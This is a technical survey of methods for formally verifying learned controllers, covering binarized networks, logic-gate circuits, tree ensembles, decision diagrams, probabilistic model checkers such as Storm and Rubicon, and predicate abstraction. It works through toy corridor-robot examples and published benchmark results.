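In a binarized neural network, the weights and the outputs of the neurons are all +1 or −1, so a neuron's output depends only on how many of its inputs match their weights. For example, a neuron with weights +1, +1 and −1 might output +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs is at least zero. This happens exactly when at least two of three conditions hold: the first input is +1, the second is +1, and the third is −1.

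A BDD can count by keeping a separate node for each possible running total. "At least k of n" takes k · (n − k + 1) tests, which is four for the example and 2,550 for 50 out of 100. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *BDD4BNN*, prove a limit of this form on the number of tests and turn every neuron of a binarized network into such a diagram. The networks' normalization layers only move the threshold, reverse the comparison or make the output constant.

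Combining the neurons is harder because a neuron in the second layer counts the outputs of the first layer, each of which is a count of the inputs, so the program has to substitute one set of diagrams into another. Zhang and colleagues keep this manageable by considering only a limited region of inputs, such as all images that differ from a given one in at most a few pixels. In each later layer, they consider only the patterns that the previous layer can produce.

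Their program handles networks with up to 784 inputs, 200 hidden neurons and four internal blocks of layers. Looking inside the network evidently lets it handle much larger networks than an earlier method, which had reached 64 inputs and five hidden neurons. *An Automata-Theoretic Approach to Synthesizing Binarized Neural Networks* (2023) describes the earlier method as a learning algorithm that builds a BDD by using a solver to check whether the current candidate matches the network.

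However, the test networks only classify handwritten digits. For a controller, the relevant region is every observation the robot could make during a run, and those observations need not resemble one another. A program that works on inputs near one image may run out of memory on that larger set. But the robot's possible observations may also be few compared with all bit patterns, in which case ignoring impossible patterns would be just as useful.

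Lazarus and Kochenderfer (2022), in *A Mixed Integer Programming Approach for Verifying Properties of Binarized Neural Networks*, check a controller that helps aircraft avoid collisions. They translate the network into an optimization problem with integer variables instead of a BDD, and they verify properties that relate the network's input to its output. Each property covers one decision at a time, so verifying it doesn't establish what happens to the aircraft after a series of decisions.

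Quantized networks, whose numbers have only a few bits, usually perform better than binarized ones but are harder to encode. According to Zhang and colleagues, BDD methods could handle only binarized networks in 2021. *An SMT-Based Approach for Verifying Binarized Neural Networks* (2020) notes that verifying quantized networks is PSPACE-hard, and that even a partly binarized network cannot readily be translated into a purely Boolean formula.

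### Controllers trained as circuits

One can also train a controller that is a logic circuit from the start, rather than encoding a network after training. Kresse and Lampert do this for simulated walking and running robots. Their controller compares each sensor reading with 63 thresholds to get 63 bits. The bits go through two layers of 1,024 lookup tables, each of which takes six bits and outputs one. Training sets the contents of the tables and which bits they read. For each motor, the controller counts the ones in that motor's share of the final layer and looks up the corresponding action.

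On four of five tasks, the circuits earn about as much reward as ordinary floating-point networks. The exception is HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, which still runs under the circuits' control but more slowly. The circuits' median reward on this task is 7,500, compared with 11,500 for the networks. A much larger circuit, with 16,384 tables per layer, raised the reward above 10,300.

Such a circuit looks well suited to a BDD. The BDD for a six-input table needs at most 29 decision nodes. Each bit of the final layer depends on at most 36 threshold bits, because its inputs are the outputs of six tables with six input bits each. The 63 threshold bits for a reading can form only 64 valid patterns, so six bits could encode them.

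Counting the final bits could undo these advantages. With three motors, each action depends on 342 final bits whose 36-bit groups overlap, so the combined diagram might be huge. The number of sensors is also a problem. In the circuits for Humanoid, a simulated person, about 275 of the 376 readings are connected on average, and these take about 1,650 bits even in the compact encoding.

Kresse and Lampert did not try to verify their controllers. The closest evidence comes from *Logic Gate Neural Networks are Good for Verification* (Kresse, Yu and colleagues, 2025), which checked similar circuits for robustness and fairness on five datasets and found them well suited to verification. But it used a SAT solver, which searches for an input that satisfies a Boolean formula, and the properties it checked did not involve a controller acting over time.

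### Controllers with memory

Suppose the lamp flashes only during the first step. To behave as before, the controller has to remember the flash, which takes one memory bit. A controller with a fixed list of memory states is called a finite-state controller. It has one function that picks the action and another that updates the memory, and a program can substitute both the same way it substitutes the monitor's update function.

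A recurrent neural network also has a memory, but its memory is a list of numbers. With 64 numbers of 32 bits each, it has 2²⁰⁴⁸ possible states. Only a few of them can occur in a short run. If the controller is deterministic and starts with a fixed memory, only nine coin flips can have affected its memory before its tenth action in the corridor, so the memory can be in at most 2⁹ = 512 different states. A program could list them all, but this limit doubles with every further step.

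Engineers usually avoid this problem by extracting a finite-state controller from the network. They run the network many times, group similar memory values, and record which action and next group follow from each group and observation. Eight groups need only three memory bits and multiply the limit on the diagram's size by eight.

When two memory values in the same group lead to different actions, the group is too coarse, and splitting it removes that conflict. Other conflicts may remain, because the engineer has only seen the memory values that came up in the recorded runs. The extracted controller is therefore usually an approximation.

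### Ordinary networks

Most neural networks use floating-point numbers, which computers store as bits. The whole network is therefore a Boolean function in principle, but a diagram that encodes it directly is usually too large to build. A binarized neuron with 100 inputs has about a hundred possible running totals, while a 32-bit sum can have billions. The diagram needs separate nodes for all the totals that could lead to different results, and every layer adds its own sums.

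Bit-exact checking is hard for other methods. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) tested eight leading program verifiers on 912 pieces of neural network code with known correct verdicts, ranging from single functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. On average, the tools gave a correct verdict in 11 percent of cases and a wrong one in 3 percent. They could not reliably handle more than one layer at a time. The study did not test run diagrams, but its results make success with a direct encoding look unlikely for now.

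Specialized network verifiers do much better and can check some properties of networks with over a million neurons. However, they usually treat the network's numbers as exact real numbers, while computers use finite precision.

### When a copy stands in for the original

If the original controller is too complicated, an engineer can verify a simpler copy. Kresse and Lampert mention a 2018 method by Bastani and colleagues that distills a trained controller into a decision tree by training the tree to imitate the controller. Rounding a network's weights or extracting a finite-state controller from it also produces a copy. The proof then applies only to the copy, and the original may behave differently.

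In the corridor, "always move right" is a fairly good copy of the controller that follows the lamp. The two agree on three decisions out of four, at every first step and at half of the second steps. The diagram correctly shows that the copy never enters the hazard, but the original enters it in a quarter of its runs.

We can bound the error if we know how often the two controllers disagree. If both face the same coins, their runs are identical until they first disagree, so their probabilities of satisfying the rule differ by at most the probability that they disagree during a run. In the corridor, that probability is 1/2 and the actual error is 1/4. If the chance of a first disagreement is at most δ at each step, the error over τ steps is at most τδ.

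A copy that matches the original in 99.9 percent of decisions may therefore give a failure rate that is off by up to one percentage point over ten steps. That is accurate enough to distinguish a failure rate of 20 percent from one of 5 percent, but not to show that failures are rarer than one in a million. It also can't establish that the original never fails, because a single decision on which the two disagree could be the one that causes a failure. The agreement rate has to come from runs of the controller in its actual environment, not just from the data used to train the copy.

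Rounding creates the same problem. Zhang and colleagues warn that a network may lose properties it had before quantization, so checking the original proves little about the rounded version that is installed. The check can miss real failures or report failures that the installed version doesn't have.

Even the real-valued version of a network only approximates the program that runs. Manino and colleagues show this with the function SoftSign, x/(|x| + 1), which in exact arithmetic never decreases as x grows. In 32-bit arithmetic, it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at a slightly larger x. The order of additions can also change the result, so the same network may give different outputs on different hardware. Manino and colleagues report that such discrepancies are large enough to invalidate many of the safety proofs that network verifiers produce.

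It is often simpler to replace the original controller with the copy than to prove that the two always choose the same action, because that proof requires encoding the original, which the copy was meant to avoid. The copy must then do the job well enough, but its disagreements with the original no longer affect the safety proof.

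## When is it better to store runs than states?

Substituting the controller for its action bits removes all choices from the model and leaves a Markov chain, which is a set of states with a fixed probability of moving from each state to each possible next one. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) describes this step as a policy "inducing" a Markov chain. If the controller has memory or the rule needs a monitor, their states become part of the chain's state. The remaining task is to calculate how likely the chain is to reach a violation within the horizon.

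A run diagram can do this, but probabilistic model checkers such as Storm and PRISM normally keep one number per state, the probability of a violation in the remaining steps, and work backward from the end of the horizon. For example, if the corridor robot moves right with probability 3/4 at each step, then from cell 1 it enters the hazard with probability 1/8, ends the step in cell 1 with probability 1/2, and reaches cell 2 with probability 3/8. From cell 2, it is equally likely to stay there or be blown back to cell 1.

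| Steps left | Violation probability from cell 0 | From cell 1 | From cell 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/8 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 3/16 | 1/16 |

The entry for cell 1 with two steps left is 1/8 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/8 + 3/8 · 0 = 3/16. The robot therefore satisfies the rule with probability 13/16, or 0.8125, the same answer as before. Each row of the table is the previous row multiplied by the transition matrix, which lists the probability of every move between states.

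This method never stores a run. It needs one copy of the matrix whatever the horizon, and each further step takes one more multiplication. The difficulty is the size of the matrix. Storm can store just the nonzero entries, which works well when each state has few possible successors. It can also store the matrix as an ADD that tests the bits of the current and next states and has the probabilities at its end nodes.

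### A matrix with too many different numbers

*Model Checking Finite-Horizon Markov Chains with Probabilistic Inference* (Holtzen, Junges and colleagues, 2021) gives an example that neither kind of matrix can handle. There are n factories. Each day, the workers at factory i start a strike with probability pᵢ if they are working, or end it with probability qᵢ if they are on strike. These probabilities differ from factory to factory. The problem is to find the probability that all the factories are on strike at the same time within h days.

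With n factories, 2ⁿ combinations of strikes are possible the next day, whatever happened today. The probability of each is a product of n factors, and because the factories differ, the products usually differ too. An ADD needs a separate end node for each different number, so it can merge very little. For ten factories, Holtzen and colleagues report an ADD with 1.9 million nodes. A decision tree with no merging would need about 2.1 million nodes for the same 1,024 × 1,024 matrix, so the ADD saves little. Listing only the nonzero entries doesn't help either, because no entry is zero. With 15 factories, the matrix has more than a billion entries.

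But the question is very easy to answer if nobody is on strike at first and the horizon is one day. The answer is then p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ. A diagram that tests one factory's decision at a time needs only n tests, all of which must come out as "strike". The whole system has 4n different probabilities, since each factory can start a strike or not and end one or not.

A run diagram avoids the explosion by storing probabilities as weights on its branches, which leaves only true and false at its end nodes. Two parts can then merge whenever the same later events lead to the same verdict, even if the factories have different probabilities. An ADD stores the probabilities at its end nodes, so parts with different probabilities can't merge.

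### Weighted model counting

This way of calculating a probability has a name in artificial intelligence, weighted model counting. A "model" here means an assignment of true or false to every variable that makes a formula true. Each variable has one weight for true and another for false. The weight of an assignment is the product of the weights it uses, and the weighted model count is the sum over all satisfying assignments:

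WMC(φ, w) = Σ (over assignments that satisfy φ) Π (over variables) w(variable's value)

The count is the probability that the formula is true if the variables are independent and each variable's two weights are the probabilities of its two values. The lazy corridor robot breaks the rule if "c₁ or c₂" is true. With a gust probability of 1/1,000, the three satisfying assignments have weights of 0.000999, 0.000999 and 0.000001, which add up to 0.001999. Adding up assignments one by one would take far too long for large formulas, but the bottom-up pass over a BDD gives the same total by taking a weighted average at each test.

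In the factory example, this can save many tests over several days. In a causal order, the diagram has to distinguish at most 2ⁿ situations before each decision, one for each set of factories that could currently be on strike. It therefore has at most h · n · 2ⁿ tests, or 102,400 for ten factories and ten days. That is far fewer than 1.9 million, but the bound still more than doubles with each added factory.

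Now that no choices are left, the tests don't have to follow the order of time. One could test factory 1's decisions on all the days, then factory 2's, and so on. The diagram would then have to keep track of the days on which every factory so far was on strike, and of the current factory's state, so it would need at most n · h · 2^(h+1) tests. For 20 factories and ten days, this limit is 409,600, compared with about 210 million for tests in order of time. With few factories and a long horizon, testing in order of time has the lower limit.

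### From a model to a program with coin flips

Holtzen and colleagues built Rubicon, a tool for storing the runs of existing models. It translates models written for PRISM into Dice, a programming language in which a variable can be set by a coin flip with any chosen probability. *Scaling Exact Inference for Discrete Probabilistic Programs* (2020) introduced Dice, whose compiler turns a program into BDDs and finds the probability of each possible result by weighted model counting.

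A PRISM model consists of variables with a limited range and a list of commands. Each command has a condition and some possible updates with their probabilities. Rubicon turns the model into three functions:

- *init* returns the start state.
- *step* takes a state, finds the command whose condition holds, flips coins to choose an update, and returns the next state. If no condition holds, it returns the same state.
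- *hit* reports whether a state is one of the target states.

The main program calls *init*, then calls *step* and then *hit* at each time step, and returns true if the run ever reached the target. For a corridor robot with a fixed controller, *step* would compute the action, flip a coin for the gust and return the new cell, and *hit* would check for cell 0. The program can also handle rules such as "dry off before recharging", because *hit* can update a monitor during the run. The compiler tests coins in the order the program flips them, so the diagram has a causal order and grows at most linearly with the horizon.

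If the conditions of several commands hold at once, PRISM picks one at random, and the Dice program needs extra flips to do the same. An update with more than two outcomes becomes a series of two-way flips. The translation keeps the parts of a model, such as the factories, separate because merging them first would give each command 2ⁿ possible updates and bring back the exponential growth before the diagram is built.

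### Where Rubicon gained and where it lost

The experiments compared Rubicon with both versions of Storm, one that lists matrix entries and one that uses ADDs, on a single thread of a server with 512 GB of memory. The factory comparison used a ten-day horizon and a 30-minute time limit. Storm and PRISM handled at most 15 factories. Rubicon handled systems with about ten times as many states before it also ran out of time, but each factory doubles the number of states, so this is only three or four more factories.

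A harder version adds weather that affects strikes at every factory, so the factories are no longer independent. Rubicon was still faster by orders of magnitude, because strikes at different factories are independent given the weather, and that is enough structure for the diagram to exploit.

Herman's protocol gives a cleaner test of the explanation. Processors in a ring flip coins until the ring settles into a stable state, and the task is to compute the probability that this happens within a given number of steps. Normally all the coins have the same bias, so many matrix entries are equal and the ADD can stay small. Holtzen and colleagues then gave each processor its own random bias. With 17 or 19 processors, the ADD version of Storm failed completely, while Rubicon and the version of Storm that lists entries were unaffected. The version that lists entries needed a lot of computation to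 build the matrix but little for each extra step, so it did best on long horizons.

The third example has eight queues, each with room for three tasks. The matrix fits in a small ADD, but the violation probabilities, one for each state, soon take too many different values for a small ADD. Rubicon was faster than listing matrix entries only up to a horizon of about ten steps.

Storing runs also makes it quick to try new probabilities, because they change only the weights in the diagram. For 15 factories, the diagram took about 40 seconds to build, and each new set of probabilities then took at most a tenth of the time Storm needed. An engineer could use this to find out how a robot's failure rate depends on the wind, provided that the controller stays the same.

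Holtzen and colleagues chose these examples to show strengths, and they report less flattering results too. On the bounded retransmission protocol (BRP), which sends a file over an unreliable channel, they describe the results as mixed. Three of their BRP tests had a horizon of 40 steps:

| BRP test | Nodes in the run diagram | Rubicon (seconds) | Storm with ADDs (seconds) | Storm listing entries (seconds) |
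|---|---|---|---|---|
| N = 16, max = 3 | 146 | 13.89 | 0.4 | under 0.1 |
| N = 16, max = 6 | 209 | 16.67 | 1.17 | under 0.1 |
| N = 64, max = 2 | 113 | 20.4 | 1.07 | under 0.1 |

Rubicon's results seem worse than "mixed", since it was not the fastest tool in any of the eight published BRP tests. The finished diagrams are tiny, so nearly all the time must have gone into building them. Holtzen and colleagues also say that Rubicon is "currently not competitive" on three other standard models: NAND (an unreliable circuit), EGL (a protocol for signing contracts) and LeaderSync (a protocol for electing a leader).

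### Many variables or few

Later comparisons also favor storing runs. *Synthesizing Tight Privacy and Accuracy Bounds via Weighted Model Counting* (2024) used Dice to analyze randomized response, a survey technique that protects privacy by randomly changing some answers. For n participants, Dice's decision diagram had size n + 2, while the model checker's Markov chain had a state for every combination of values. Running Dice once also gave the probabilities of all the outputs, while the model checker had to be run separately for each pair of input and output.

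Gürtler and Kaminski compared *noDice*, their extension of Dice, with Storm on a wider range of problems. They allowed 20 minutes for each.

| Problem | States in Storm's model | Nodes in *noDice*'s diagrams | *noDice* (seconds) | Storm (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random values for 40 variables in a logic puzzle | 12 trillion | 47,000 | 20 | over 1,200 |
| Collecting 14 coupons | 55 million | 11 million | 96 | 642 |
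| Packets in a network, largest case | 60,000 | 120,000 | 67 | 0.08 |
| Contract exchange, largest case | 500,000 | 5,800 | 234 | 0.33 |
| "Alarm", a network of medical variables | 18 quadrillion | 120,000 | 161 | 5.3 |

Gürtler and Kaminski conclude that diagrams do better than Storm when states take many variables to describe, and worse when they take few. The packet problem needs only two variables, the packet's status and the number of rounds left. They don't explain one exception, the medical network, which has an enormous number of states that Storm's own decision diagrams handle easily.

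A method can be slow even when its diagrams are small. In the contract problem, the diagrams have about one node for every 86 of Storm's states, yet *noDice* took roughly 700 times as long. After building the diagrams, it needed only six milliseconds to calculate the probabilities. In the packet problem, making the network five times as long made the diagrams five times as large but multiplied the total time by 30.

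### A third option on graphics processors

A tool called Tessa outperformed Rubicon's approach on the examples originally used to support that approach. *Tensor Probabilistic Model Checking of Finite-Horizon Markov Chains (Extended Version)* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) stores the current probability of every state in a tensor, a grid of numbers with one dimension per variable. A program updates the grid directly, without ever writing out the transition matrix. The program runs well on a graphics processor because it does the same simple arithmetic everywhere in the grid. Decision diagrams don't run well on graphics processors because they consist of nodes pointing to other nodes.

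Li and colleagues reran the queue, weather-factory and Herman models. On the largest instance of each that any older method could solve, Tessa was over 100 times as fast as the next-best tool. With a horizon of 500 steps, it was about 40 times as fast on the queues and over 300 times as fast on Herman's protocol. Dice was not the second-fastest tool on the largest instances of the factory and Herman models.

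The comparison is between a graphics processor and ordinary processors, which Li and colleagues defend by arguing that the older methods can't make good use of graphics processors. The grid must also fit in the graphics processor's memory, which was 11 GB in these tests. For models in which each state has few successors, Storm usually needs less space.

Storing states can work well in the factory example partly because a grid for ten factories has only 1,024 numbers. A program that updates one factory at a time does about n · 2ⁿ small calculations per day for n factories, roughly the maximum number of tests in the run diagram for a day. Much of Rubicon's advantage on this example therefore came from treating each factory separately, which does not require storing runs. Storing runs has a more distinctive advantage when most combinations of variables make no difference to the verdict, as in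 the logic puzzle. A full grid for 40 yes-or-no variables would have about a trillion entries, while the diagrams have 47,000 nodes.

### Finite horizons and fixed choices

Holtzen and colleagues name two main limits, one of which is that a diagram can store only finitely many runs. It therefore can't directly show whether a robot will ever enter the hazard, but it can be used to bound the probability. The probability of a violation within h steps is a lower bound on the probability of a violation at any time. For an upper bound, the program calculates the probability of reaching, within h steps, a state from which no violation is possible, and subtracts it from 1.

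The lazy robot breaks the rule within ten steps with probability 1,023/1,024, so the lower bound is already above 0.999. The robot that always moves right cannot break the rule, even from the start, so its upper bound is 0. In a finite chain, the two bounds approach each other as the horizon grows, though this may take a very long time. The matrix method can instead solve equations for an unlimited horizon.

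The other limit is that Dice allows coin flips but no free choices. Rubicon can check a controller whose choices are already fixed, but it can't look for a better one or treat the wind as an opponent. Holtzen and colleagues point out that earlier work by Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia shows the idea itself does not have this limit. *noDice* has since added free choices to Dice, and *Scaling Optimization Over Uncertainty via Compilation* presents *dappl*, a language for finding the decisions with the highest expected reward.

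A run diagram is also specific to one question, so a new rule usually needs a new diagram, whereas one Markov chain can be used for many rules.

### Translating between chains and circuits

The two methods calculate the same probabilities. *Reasoning with Probabilities* (Salmani and Derkinderen, 2026) gives a systematic way to turn one into the other for Markov chains without cycles, in which a run can never return to a state it has left. The chains may be parametric, meaning that some probabilities are symbols for unknown values.

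The chain is translated into an arithmetic circuit, a graph of additions and multiplications with numbers or logical facts at the bottom. Programs for weighted model counting often compile formulas into such circuits. Each state of the chain becomes an addition, and each transition becomes a multiplication of its probability, the value of the next state, and the values of the facts that hold there. To find the probability of reaching a state where some fact holds, the program sets the opposite of that fact to 0 and all other facts to 1, then evaluates the circuit. This works as long as no run passes through states with contradictory facts.

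The corridor calculation 1/8 · 1 + 1/2 · 1/8 + 3/8 · 0 already has this form, as a sum of three products. The corridor has cycles because the robot can return to cell 1, but including the number of steps left in the state removes them.

A circuit can be converted to a Markov chain only if its weights behave like probabilities. If the weights at an addition sum to less than 1, the remainder goes to an extra state from which nothing else happens. A circuit can calculate the probabilities of independent events, such as clouds and an earthquake, separately and multiply them. A Markov chain has no operation for this, so it has to branch on the clouds first and then, from each outcome, on the earthquake.

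The translations preserve the structure of the original, so a technique that simplifies one representation may also help with the other. Model checkers, for example, merge states with identical future behavior. Salmani and Derkinderen show with small examples that this can remove an independent event irrelevant to the question, much as a circuit does by keeping its factors separate. They ran no new experiments and leave the extension to chains with cycles over a finite horizon, which Rubicon handles, for future work.

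### What a trained controller would change

These benchmarks are protocols, queues, factories, logic puzzles and networks of variables, and none contains a trained controller. They are regular because people wrote them as short programs. They don't show whether enough of that regularity remains when a neural network makes the decisions.

A controller that randomizes may choose each action with a different probability in every state. An ADD would then need a separate end node for each different number. Rubicon has a similar problem because Dice accepts only constants as coin probabilities, so Rubicon has to write out a separate flip for every combination of values on which a probability depends. With a thousand states, the code for a single step could contain a thousand different flips.

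A deterministic controller adds no probabilities, but it can make independent parts of the system depend on each other. Suppose a trained network uses the state of all ten factories each morning to choose where to send a negotiator. Each factory's chance of a strike then depends on the state of the others. The diagram must keep track of the network's choice until the last factory has been processed, which can make the diagram up to ten times as wide.

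## What has been verified about learned controllers this way?

None of the studies in this section puts a trained controller into a decision diagram that stores sets of runs. The closest direct evidence comes from Schubert and Höller, who check trained controllers with binary decision diagrams that store sets of states.

A state-set diagram tests the bits of a state and ends in true if that state is in the set. To check a controller, a program begins with the possible start states and repeatedly adds every state the robot could reach in one more step. If the set ever contains an unsafe state, the controller is unsafe. If a step adds nothing new and the set has no unsafe states, the controller is safe however long it runs, because the set contains every state the robot can reach.

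For example, a longer corridor has eight cells, numbered 0 to 7. Cell 0 is again the hazard, and gusts still push the robot one cell to the left. The robot starts in cell 5, and its controller moves right in cells 0 to 2 and stays put in cells 3 to 7.

| Steps taken | Cells the robot may have reached |
|---|---|
| 0 | 5 |
| 1 | 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 3, 4, 5 |

A robot in cell 2 moves right, and a gust can only push it back to cell 2, so the fourth step adds nothing and the controller is therefore safe forever.

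The diagrams can be very small. Three bits number the eight cells, and the final set contains exactly the cells whose first two bits differ (010, 011, 100 and 101), so its diagram has three tests and ignores the last bit.

However, a set of states contains no probabilities, so the search can't distinguish likely violations from very unlikely ones. A run diagram can be used to distinguish them, but only up to its horizon.

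### Controllers made of many trees

Schubert and Höller check controllers made of many decision trees. Each tree tests the state variables and gives each action a score. The controller adds up the scores from all the trees and picks the action with the highest total. In the paper's example, three trees give two actions the scores (6, 1), (5, 8) and (1, 5). The totals are 12 and 14, so the controller picks the second action.

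For each action, the search requires the set of states in which the controller picks it. Schubert and Höller call this set the action's policy region. Since there may be billions of states, they work out the regions from the trees instead of evaluating the controller in each state.

Two small trees can produce the corridor controller above:

| Tree | Test | Scores if true (stay, right) | Scores if false (stay, right) |
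|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell < 3 | 1, 4 | 3, 1 |
| 2 | cell < 5 | 1, 2 | 4, 0 |

A program can find the regions by splitting the state space into boxes, each a range of values for each variable. It goes down all the trees together and cuts the current box at each test. Here it finds three boxes. The totals are (2, 6) in cells 0 to 2, so the robot moves right. They are (4, 3) in cells 3 and 4 and (7, 1) in cells 5 to 7, so the robot stays. The program skips the fourth combination of test results because no cell is both below 3 and at least 5.

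Twenty trees with 16 leaves each have 16²⁰ combinations, or about 10²⁴, although most of the boxes may be empty. To avoid checking every combination, the program can stop early when the remaining trees can't change the winner. In one example, an action leads by 13 points and the last two trees can reduce its lead by at most 7 and 5, or 12 in total, so the program assigns the whole box to that action without checking those two trees.

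The other way uses algebraic decision diagrams (ADDs), whose end nodes can hold lists of scores. The program turns each tree into an ADD and adds the ADDs together. It then replaces each list of totals with the winning action and extracts one BDD per action. In the corridor, the summed diagram has three end nodes, two of which become "stay" and merge.

Both methods calculate the regions for the entire state space before the search begins. Schubert and Höller found that this calculation usually took longer than the search, often by orders of magnitude. Much of it is also unnecessary, since a good controller may never visit most of the states.

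The incremental variant calculates the regions during the search, and only for the states that the current step needs. Before adding the ADDs, it simplifies each one with an operator that lets the diagram take any value outside those states. At the start of the corridor search, the only relevant cell is 5. Both tests are false there, so each tree shrinks to a single end node. The variant repeats the calculation at every step, but with much smaller diagrams.

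### How the search uses the regions

The controllers operate in planning problems whose variables are integers with a limited range. A variable with values from l to u takes ⌈log₂(u − l + 1)⌉ bits. A transition's diagram uses two copies of these bits, one for the current state and one for the next. In the corridor, the diagram for "stay" returns true if the next cell is the current cell or the one to its left. An action can have several possible results, and the search follows all of them.

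At each step, the program does the following:

1. It checks whether any of the current states is unsafe. If so, it returns "unsafe", and it can reconstruct a run that leads there.
2. It removes the goal states, because what happens after the robot reaches the goal doesn't count.
3. For each action, it takes the current states in that action's region and uses the transition diagrams to find their possible successors.
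4. It stops and returns "safe" if the set of states no longer changes.

As written, the published pseudocode keeps only the states from the latest step, so it would never stop for a controller that alternates forever between two safe states. The paper's background section instead describes a search that keeps every state reached so far, which must stop because there are finitely many states.

Although the property is called "reach-avoid", "safe" covers only the avoiding. A controller that circles without reaching the goal therefore counts as safe. So does one that picks an action that is impossible in the current state, because the run then has no next state. An engineer would need a separate check to show that the controller reaches the goal.

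Reach-avoid properties can't directly express rules about the order of events, but an engineer could check such a rule by adding a monitor's bits to the state and treating every state where the rule has been violated as unsafe.

### Thirty controllers

Schubert and Höller tested their method on 30 controllers from an existing benchmark set. Each check could use one processor thread and up to 12 hours and 4 GB of memory. The benchmark problems involve stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, and storing aircraft parts that arrive on Airbus's Beluga transport planes. For comparison, they also ran policy predicate abstraction (PPA), an established method that groups similar states instead of storing exact sets of states.

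The incremental variant gave a verdict for 27 controllers and PPA for 26. Box splitting managed 25, and ADDs for the entire state space managed 20. (The paper's text puts the gap between these last two at four controllers, but its table shows five.)

The total numbers are close, but the times often aren't. The table shows nine controllers. Some are made of gradient-boosted trees, in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones, and others are random forests, whose trees are trained independently. In the blocks problems, only some controllers receive each action's cost as input. Times are in seconds, and the box-splitting column shows the fastest of six versions.

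| Controller | Trees (maximum depth) | Box splitting | Incremental ADDs | PPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, boosted, sees costs | 20 (8) | no result | 138 | 3,153 |
| 6 blocks, forest, sees costs | 10 (10) | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| 8 blocks, boosted, doesn't see costs | 30 (8) | no result | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| 8 blocks, forest, sees costs | 5 (6) | 8 | 10 | no result |
| 8 blocks, forest, doesn't see costs | 30 (15) | 4,339 | no result | no result |
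| 8 blocks, boosted, sees costs | 20 (8) | no result | no result | no result |
| Truck, boosted | 10 (4) | 3 | 2 | 1,075 |
| Truck, forest | 20 (15) | 3,472 | no result | no result |
| Beluga 5, forest | 30 (6) | 210 | under 1 | 15 |

Every method finished within seven seconds on the ten four-block controllers. The incremental variant was faster on larger problems. It was about 23 times as fast as PPA on one six-block controller and eight times as fast on an eight-block one.

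The incremental variant and PPA both failed on two random forests that box splitting solved. Each forest has at least 20 trees up to 15 levels deep, and a tree that deep can have 32,768 leaves. The paper doesn't explain the failure. A likely reason is that so many leaves produce a huge number of different totals, and an ADD can't merge parts with different totals even when the same action wins, whereas box splitting stores only the winning action.

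No method determined whether one boosted controller for eight blocks is safe, but the incremental variant proved that it has no unsafe run of up to 28 steps. Like the proofs a run diagram gives, this one covers only a limited number of steps.

Of the other 29 controllers, 28 are safe and one, the boosted truck controller, is unsafe. The success rate is high partly because the benchmark excludes controllers that broke the rule in simulated runs from 10,000 random start states. The truck controller apparently passed that test, yet the symbolic search found a violation after one step.

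These are early results. Schubert and Höller's paper was on the program for June 29, 2026, at the *Workshop on Reliability In Planning and Learning (RIPL; joint with HSRL)* at ICAPS, a conference on automated planning. The workshop reviews its papers but also encourages work in progress.

### Grouping states instead of storing them

PPA comes from *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann, 2022). It groups together states that satisfy the same predicates, such as "the cell number is at most 1". It then draws an arrow from one group to another if the controller can go from any state in the first to any state in the second. The controller is safe if no sequence of arrows leads from a group with a start state to a group with an unsafe state.

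In the eight-cell corridor, the single predicate "in cell 0" puts cells 1 to 7 in one group. The controller moves right in cell 1, so it can't enter the hazard from any cell in the group. This proves the controller safe immediately, while the state-set search needed four steps.

Grouping can also cause false alarms. Suppose the controller would keep the robot in cell 1 instead of moving it right. A gust could then push the robot from cell 1 into the hazard, so there is an arrow from the large group to cell 0. But the robot starts in cell 5 and never reaches cell 1, so it can never make the move that the arrow represents.

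*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) added a refinement loop to remove such false alarms. When the program finds a sequence of arrows to an unsafe group, it checks whether a real run follows that sequence. If not, it adds a predicate that separates the state that caused the false arrow from the states the robot can reach. In the corridor, the predicate "is the cell number at most 1?" separates them. Cells 2 to 7 then form their own group, and no arrow leads out of it. With finitely many states, the refinement eventually gives the right answer, given enough time and memory.

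The main difficulty is deciding whether an arrow exists. The program has to use a solver to check whether at least one state in one group leads to another group under the controller, and this check has to include the controller's entire function. For neural networks, Vinzent and colleagues used Marabou, a solver designed for such networks.

### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

The benchmark controllers come from *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024), which examines whether a tree ensemble can perform the same task as a neural network and be easier to verify.

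Jain and colleagues replaced Marabou with Veritas, a solver for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only conditions that give a range for each variable, but PPA also needs conditions that relate variables, such as y − x = 3. For each pair of values that breaks such a condition, they added a tree that lowers the score of the action being checked so much that the controller can't choose it. If Veritas finds a state where the controller still chooses the action, that state must meet the condition. The number of extra trees grows exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but conditions in these problems usually involve only a few variables.

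PPA took at least ten times as long with the general-purpose solvers Z3 and Gurobi as with the specialized solver, except on the smallest blocks problems, where Gurobi was competitive.

Jain and colleagues trained the tree ensembles to imitate neural networks. In each problem with integer variables, they recorded a network's decisions in runs from 5,000 random start states, then trained ensembles of 5 to 30 trees on those decisions. The best ensembles nearly always chose the same action as the networks and reached the goal about as often, except in some of the Beluga problems.

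PPA finished sooner on the ensembles than on their teacher networks in almost every case, often by orders of magnitude. It proved several ensembles safe, sometimes in seconds, while the check of the corresponding network timed out after 12 hours.

This is a good reason to use the tree ensemble as the controller when a proof is essential, since a proof about a copy doesn't apply to the original. In another experiment, on a wheeled robot with real-valued sensors, one network was unsafe but the ensembles that imitated it were safe. The network drove forward at the last step before a wall, while the ensembles turned. Jain and colleagues call this a coincidence, since nothing in the training rewarded it.

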